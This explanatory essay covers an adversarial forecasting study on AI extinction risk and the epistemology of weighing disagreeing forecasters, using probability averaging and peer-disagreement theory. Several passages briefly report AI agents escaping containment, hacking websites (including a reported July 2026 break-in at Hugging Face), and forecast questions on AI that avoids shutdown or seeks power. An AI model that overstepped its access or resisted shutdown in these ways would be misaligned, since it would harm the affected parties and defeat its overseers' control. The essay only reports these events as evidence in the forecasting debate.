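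| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

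Adversarial collaborations between academics don't often end with one side adopting the other's view either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### How well the groups understood each other

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics' own arguments were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theory. The concerned participants gave almost the same list when they described the sceptics' position. The sceptics correctly named the concerned side's arguments as the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling what an AI wants, and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless.

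The sceptics did miss one argument, which was important because it is the reverse of their own leading argument. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version of the list left it out.

Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group's list of their arguments, though some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Summarising an argument is also easier than judging it, but the lists are good evidence that the two groups were not simply ignorant of each other's reasons.

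### Finding and scoring cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. FRI and the participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions that seemed to deserve more care. (In a companion study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions.)

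For each crux, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think of the risk. The researchers could work out the estimate after a "no", because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one:

P(catastrophe if no) = [P(catastrophe) - P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes)] / [1 - P(yes)].

The best short-run crux was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild".

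| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the researchers took the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460), or about 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The gap they should expect once they know the answer is then

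0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The best crux would therefore close about one point of a gap of nearly 23. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, which they express as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points. Their figure is larger because their measure of disagreement in effect multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds.

A "yes" would worry both Blake and Yael more and widen the gap between them in points. But a "no" is more likely, and it would narrow the gap by reassuring Yael while hardly affecting Blake, so the expected gap shrinks.

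The sceptics' estimates were so low that they could not expect them to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of encountering evidence that would raise it to 1%, because that possibility alone would account for the whole 0.1%. Two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030 would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance.

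The groups also trusted different people. Among the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers (who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

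However, people may not know what would change their minds. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about growing disasters, their median estimate after a "yes" was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so they now found the event slightly reassuring instead of alarming, perhaps because it would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of policy news.

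### What has happened to the cruxes

Most of the cruxes formally resolve in 2030, but some have in effect been settled already. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems, which on any ordinary reading it has now done. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. It was still a poor crux, because the two groups expected to remain far apart whatever the answer. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% and 23.75% respectively.

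Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new warning sign. His objection doesn't apply to FRI's sceptics on mathematics, because they said in 2023 that AI's success there would hardly change their views.

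The sceptics may have underestimated the chance of AI breakouts. The median sceptic gave the dangerous abilities METR tests for a 1% chance of appearing by 2030, and said that their appearance would raise the risk from AI tenfold, to 1%. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came close to demonstrating these abilities, but escaping from a test is easier than surviving a determined attempt at shutdown.

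Another crux was whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power and its developer would try to disable or destroy it in response. The July break-in meets the power-seeking condition because autonomous hacking counts, but a "yes" also requires that the developer tried to disable or destroy the system. A "yes" would move the median sceptic to only 0.2% and the median concerned participant to 30%.

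### The differences that remained

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

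The sceptics thought the last few tasks might take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots would lag behind software and that businesses would be slow to adopt both. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

These expectations about speed affected when each group thought things might go wrong. Participants estimated the probability of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

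| When a very bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

Over a thousand years, then, the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about AI in general, but they remained far apart on extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by then, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. They also differed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, with medians of 32% and 1%, so the disagreement wasn't just about whether a few people would survive.

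The forecasters still disagreed partly because they had different views about what an AI would want, much as Field's two clusters of experts did. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any large goal could use the planet's resources, and people might die as a side effect.

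The groups also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics considered it extraordinary to claim that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group considered it extraordinary to claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than itself. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics therefore multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

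If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 1 - 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both calculations are correct, and each step could sound reasonable to someone who had not seen the other calculation.

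Finally, the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that reality usually turns out differently from such arguments, and wanted evidence of an AI actually doing something dangerous. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference came from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument has probably failed if it can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. A third wondered whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. The study covered only AI, so it can't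 settle this.

### What an ability test could detect

An ability test has right answers, so it can detect only differences caused by mistakes. It could show whether people multiply probabilities correctly, follow an argument with many steps and keep their forecasts consistent. These skills matter even among good forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

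A reasoning test can't show whether a step towards extinction has a 25% chance, or whether AI will spread slowly like most inventions or displace humans as humans displaced large mammals. Two people with perfect scores could start from different precedents and put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 23%. They could also disagree about where the burden of proof lies and what to expect over the next thousand years.

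Trust in long arguments is a partial exception. Researchers couldn't grade it with a test, but they could collect predictions that rested on such arguments and check how many came true. FRI hopes to study whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others.

Personality or loyalty to a camp might also explain some of the disagreement. FRI noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These are only impressions of 22 people, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, a title that is hard to earn without diligence.

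The study shows that people can disagree enormously about AI risk without an obvious difference in skill. Most of the sceptics had top forecasting records, and several of the concerned participants also had strong public records. The study can't show whether more able people worry more about AI, because FRI chose the participants for their opinions.

### Two forecasts of AI progress

Evidence can move a well-informed person's forecast a long way. On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have said was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

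AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can find proofs but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the problem without doing either, and would need those abilities even less in AI research. Companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model, and they can test that without a new theory. He also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier.

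Patel had a public position to give up. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI models' poor ability to learn limits how much work they can do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought most people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, though he worried that some had now overcorrected.

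Two weeks after Patel's essay, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He said this in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil knew about the same advances but doubted that they showed what Patel thought. For progress to explode, AI would have to improve itself many times over with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

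Erdil may have moved his date earlier too, since a previous interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. He also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed and beat any video game on the online store Steam. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are also forecasts of slightly different events, because "full automation" may take longer than matching experts in every field.

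The disagreement about an explosion is also much smaller than the one in FRI's study. Evidence that multiplied Erdil's odds by four would take him from 20% to 50%. A sceptic in FRI's study would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 210 to go from 0.12% to 20%.

Patel and Erdil were forecasting when AI will become very capable, not whether it will cause human extinction. Timing matters to some sceptics. One, called James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If he came to expect superintelligence by 2030, he should presumably raise his estimate for 2100. A sceptic who doubts that an AI would ever want to kill everyone would have much less reason to raise theirs.

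## How much weight to give ability when forecasters disagree

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the same evidence together and still gave very different probabilities for an explosion in AI progress. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, ideally rational people who started from the same assumptions could not have disagreed in this way. The theorem's conditions show what capable people may be disagreeing about, and how much weight to give their ability when choosing between their forecasts.

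### Why ideal reasoners would agree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people with the same prior probabilities must have equal current estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. A prior probability is the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

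To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Fay's estimate is 20% and Gus's is 5%. Fay's private evidence may vary, but she says 20% in every situation that fits the common knowledge. She would therefore still say 20% if she forgot her private evidence and kept only the common knowledge, and Gus would likewise still say 5%. But they would then have the same information and the same priors, so they could not give different answers.

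In Aumann's example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. Fay tosses it once in private, sees heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Gus also tosses it once, sees tails, and says 1/3. When they compare estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3 and then moved to 3/4. So people with separate evidence should sometimes settle on an estimate outside the range of their first ones.

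Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, at random, and Fay and Gus each estimate the probability that it is either A or D. Fay learns only whether the card is one of A and B or one of C and D. Gus learns only whether it is D. If the card is A, Fay's estimate is 1/2 and Gus's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Gus can't be sure that Fay knows his, because if the card were C, she would think it might be D, in which case his estimate would be 1. If they announced their estimates in turn, starting with Gus, his 1/3 would show Fay that the card wasn't D. She would then answer 0 if it were C, so Gus would learn from her answer of 1/2 that it wasn't C and would move to 1/2 himself.

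Forecasters who debate each other announce their estimates, so lasting disagreement suggests that their priors differ or that someone is reasoning badly. Aumann knew that people who respect each other often disagree strongly, and he suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unwelcome information.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed later work and found that the theorem still holds without most of its assumptions. For instance, people's estimates should still be close if they are unlikely to have misunderstood each other, even if they can't be certain. They can even have many biases, as long as some part of their mind corrects for them, as a good chief executive corrects for staff who exaggerate. But the theorem doesn't hold if their priors differ.

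Cowen and Hanson think most disagreement comes from people's prior belief, held without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this bias in others, for example when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break rules they expect others to follow, usually without noticing.

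Richard Hanania called the economist Hanson one of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive, but Hanson's paper with Cowen gives little support to anyone who appeals to intelligence. If Mary has better eyesight than John, both should trust her description of a distant car more than his, and they will end up agreeing. Likewise, if Mary is more intelligent, both should give her opinion more weight, and they will still end up agreeing. When two people keep disagreeing, at least one of them probably isn't giving the other's opinion its proper weight, and their relative intelligence matters mainly as a clue to which of them is deceiving himself. Cowen and Hanson's impression is that people with high IQs disagree as often as everyone else.

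They also describe a sign that people are neglecting each other's opinions. If Mary can predict that John's next estimate will be lower than hers, John is not making full use of what she told him. Any concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate could have predicted that the sceptics' next estimates would be lower than their own. Self-flattery is one possible reason, but the two groups also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies, which is a difference in priors that doesn't involve self-flattery.

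### When equals disagree

Philosophers have asked what people should do when someone equally reliable disagrees with them. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. He also thinks that if two weather forecasters with equally good Brier scores put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

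*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends this "equal weight view" with an example in which you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You start out thinking you are equally good at it, but whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that your friend is the one who is wrong. After enough disagreements, you will be almost certain that you are the better judge, without having learned who won any of the races. That is absurd, so you should have been only 50% confident each time.

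Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose two generally reliable people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 30%. Both misread it, one saying 70% and the other 90%. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for them to split the difference and believe 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that two mistakes could justify a belief so easily. On his "total evidence view", people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a reliable person read it differently.

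Kelly thinks that even people who have reasoned well should take other people's views into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof that every colleague independently rejects. The mathematician should become less confident, because even good mathematicians sometimes mistake a bad proof for a good one. But a valid proof is very strong evidence, so one colleague's doubts should not reduce the mathematician's confidence to 50%.

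*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) reports that the equal weight view has had a largely negative reception. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) discusses the objection that many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident that it is true. This is a problem for the view as a universal rule, but it hardly affects the advice about the restaurant bill.

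Kelly's view suits readers who can judge the arguments about AI risk for themselves, while the equal weight view suits those who, like Maciej Cegłowski, doubt that they can.

### What makes someone an equal

Under Elga's definition, you count someone as an equal, or "epistemic peer", on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Other philosophers have defined peers by their intelligence, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. A brilliant friend who is drunk, or who has heard only half of the evidence, is not your peer by Elga's definition.

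Intelligence only slightly lowers a forecaster's chance of error on a single question. In the first IARPA tournament, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen participants would have done better on any one question about 52% of the time. So if all you know about two forecasters is which one is more intelligent, their forecasts deserve almost equal weight.

Deciding who counts as an equal is harder when a question is tied to many others. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, however clever Beth is. AI risk is similar. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will distrust the judgement of people who rely on them, and those people may think the sceptic overlooks anything without a precedent.

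Elga considers the objection that Ann should set aside the whole group of connected questions before judging Beth. He answers that this would leave Ann with too little of her moral outlook to have a definite opinion of Beth's reliability. The equal weight view therefore gives no answer in the deepest disagreements. A reader who hasn't taken a side on AI is in a better position than Ann, because they can still look for evidence that both camps accept, such as scored forecasts.

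### A hundred people and three opinions

Ability is a weak guide, and agreement among many able people can make up for this only if they reached their views independently. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their judgement should far outweigh yours. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on a distinction that almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted and most Harvard-trained ones rejected. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A student who adopts a good teacher's view may well be right, but the student's agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own judgement.

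A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance s², and that any two people's errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n - 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m people with unrelated errors has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ).

If 100 people's errors correlate at 0.3, they provide as much information as 100/30.7, or about three, independent people.

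| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | A million people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people join a group, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. The Royal Society members' letter about AI began with 42 signatories and grew to almost 200. If the signatories' errors correlate at 0.3, the extra signatures raised the letter's value from about 3.2 independent opinions to about 3.3.

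The formula also shows why a big group needn't outweigh a small one. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, they would count as 3.2 and 3.1 independent people. If individuals in both groups are equally accurate, someone combining their forecasts should then give the groups nearly equal weight.

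The correlation that matters, ρ, is between people's errors, not their answers. A hundred people who all say that 7 × 8 is 56 agree because they are right. Nobody knows the errors in estimates of AI extinction risk, so nobody can calculate ρ, and the 0.3 is only an illustration. A reader can still ask whether people learned about the subject from the same few books and friends. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that even forecasters who never speak to each other often rely on the same information. In their example, 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters make the same forecast. The twentieth may know something useful that an ordinary average would give little weight to.

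### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

A reader who treats two forecasters as equals might take the middle of their estimates, but Cowen and Hanson point out that there are many ways to define the middle. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the median concerned participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One such middle, the plain average, is about 10%.

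Averaging in log-odds gives a very different answer. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the natural logarithm of that is -1.39. A probability of 0.12% has odds of 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the natural logarithm of that is -6.72. The average of the two logarithms is -4.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

The reader might think that one forecaster is abler and deserves twice the weight:

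| | Equal weight | Double weight for 20% | Double weight for 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10.1% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Average in log-odds | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

Changing the averaging rule changes the combined forecast by a factor of six, whereas doubling one forecaster's weight changes it by a factor of 2.4 at most. For the log-odds average to reach 10%, the reader would have to give the concerned forecaster nearly six times the sceptic's weight.

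A difference in intelligence usually justifies far less than a two-to-one weight. If the more intelligent forecaster has a 52% chance of being more accurate, weights of 52 and 48 are about right. When the concerned forecaster is the more intelligent, those weights raise the plain average from 10.1% to 10.5% and the log-odds average from 1.7% to 1.9%.

Each rule suits a different kind of disagreement. The plain average is correct if the reader thinks that one of the two forecasters has the right picture of the world and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which averages to about 10%. The log-odds average makes more sense if both forecasters are reading the same evidence with random errors that are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten.

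If the sceptic's estimate were 0.0001%, which was the lowest in the group, the plain average would still be 10%, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.05%. The plain average therefore hardly depends on how sceptical the sceptic is, but one extremely confident person can almost determine the log-odds average.

After eight weeks of debate, random misreadings probably explained little of the gap between the two groups. They had different ideas about what AI would want and about who had to prove what. That looks more like a choice between two pictures of the world, which favours the plain average, though a reader who finds one picture more plausible should weight it accordingly. (Someone with a 10% chance of being right that the risk is 20% still contributes two percentage points to the total.)

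### What to check, and in what order

A reader comparing two forecasters can check five things, starting with the most useful:

1. their record on similar questions
2. their knowledge of the subject and of the opposing case
3. their independence
4. their incentives
5. their general ability

It is best to rank the criteria for judging forecasters before looking at what each one believes. Cowen and Hanson list possible signs of self-deception, including self-interest, strong emotion and refusal to consider contrary arguments. They warn that people who want to justify a disagreement may stress whichever sign counts against their opponent.

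A forecaster's record is the first thing to consider because past accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, and because it already reflects whatever the person's intelligence, effort and knowledge contribute. But records on similar questions are hard to find. Nobody has a record on human extinction, and in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was not clearly related to their estimates of long-run risk. A record can therefore show that a forecaster is careless or overconfident, but it may not show which of two good forecasters is better.

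Knowledge comes next because intelligence can't make up for evidence that a person has never seen. Timothy Gowers, an outstanding mathematician, found that his early objections to AI risk came from the introductory level of the debate. A good test of knowledge is whether each forecaster can state the other's best arguments in a form that the other accepts. In the IARPA data, fluid intelligence predicted accuracy better than political knowledge did, which is a case for ranking ability above knowledge. But those forecasters could look up most of what they needed in an afternoon, while the arguments about AI risk take longer to learn. Once both forecasters have learned them, knowledge no longer separates the two, and ability may rank higher.

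Independence affects how much a person's opinion adds to other people's, not how likely it is to be right. It therefore matters less than knowledge when there are only two forecasters, since a well-informed person who learned everything from a good teacher is still worth listening to once. Independence should come first for a reader looking at an open letter or a survey, because 200 people may have only three independent opinions among them.

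Incentives come fourth because they rarely give a reason to trust one side over the other. People on both sides have jobs and friends to lose. Incentives should rank higher when only one forecaster has a large stake in the answer, or when someone's estimate goes against their interests. Yoshua Bengio, for example, wanted to feel good about his life's work, so his conclusion that it might be dangerous is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking.

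General ability comes last because the other checks already capture much of its effect, and because most prominent people in the debate have plenty of it. The best argument for ranking it higher is that a test can measure it immediately. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that such tests help tournament organisers identify likely good forecasters before anyone has made a forecast. If two strangers with no forecasting records have just read the same briefing on a new question, ability may be the most useful thing to know about them.

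### Judging an argument by who believes it

Any popular view has many unintelligent supporters, so their support is a poor reason to reject it, though some people do. Since 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, millions of them must be below average in intelligence, whether or not the danger is real. Their concern would be evidence against the danger only if they were more likely to be concerned when the danger wasn't real than when it was. Elga allows for this with somebody who has been wrong often enough about closely related questions. A low IQ alone doesn't make a person reliably wrong, so it is a reason to give their opinion little weight, not to believe the opposite.

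People also tend to use this objection selectively. Cowen and Hanson observe that many people dismiss opponents as less intelligent but don't defer to opponents who are clearly more intelligent. If you would still dismiss someone after learning that they had a high test score, intelligence isn't your real reason for dismissing them.

The fact that some brilliant people believe an argument is almost no evidence that it is right. A country with 250 million adults has five million in the top 2% for intelligence. If only 1% of those five million hold some view, it has 50,000 highly intelligent supporters, enough to fill conferences and write excellent books. It would be stronger evidence if able people held the view much more often than other people who had studied the same arguments.

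Brilliant people are also better at making a weak argument sound convincing, which was part of Cegłowski's worry about believers in superintelligence. And they may have shown their brilliance in a different subject from the one they are forecasting. A Turing Award is good evidence that someone understands neural networks, but weaker evidence that they can predict how governments will respond to an AI disaster.

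### When to defer to able people

Deferring to able people is still reasonable when a question mainly tests the ability they have shown and they have worked on it separately. If 99 people who are good at arithmetic independently get the same answer to a long multiplication, and you get a different one, you should assume you made a mistake. Parts of the AI debate are like this. Someone who can't check whether a forecaster has combined five probabilities correctly, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises, should trust several able people who have checked.

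Skill at logic doesn't show whether an argument's premises are true. A reader could still reasonably give able people's views on the premises some extra weight if a representative survey found that they clearly favored one side after studying both. But prominent and very able people now give estimates of the risk ranging from close to zero to 99.99%, so a reader who decides to defer to able people still has to choose which ones.
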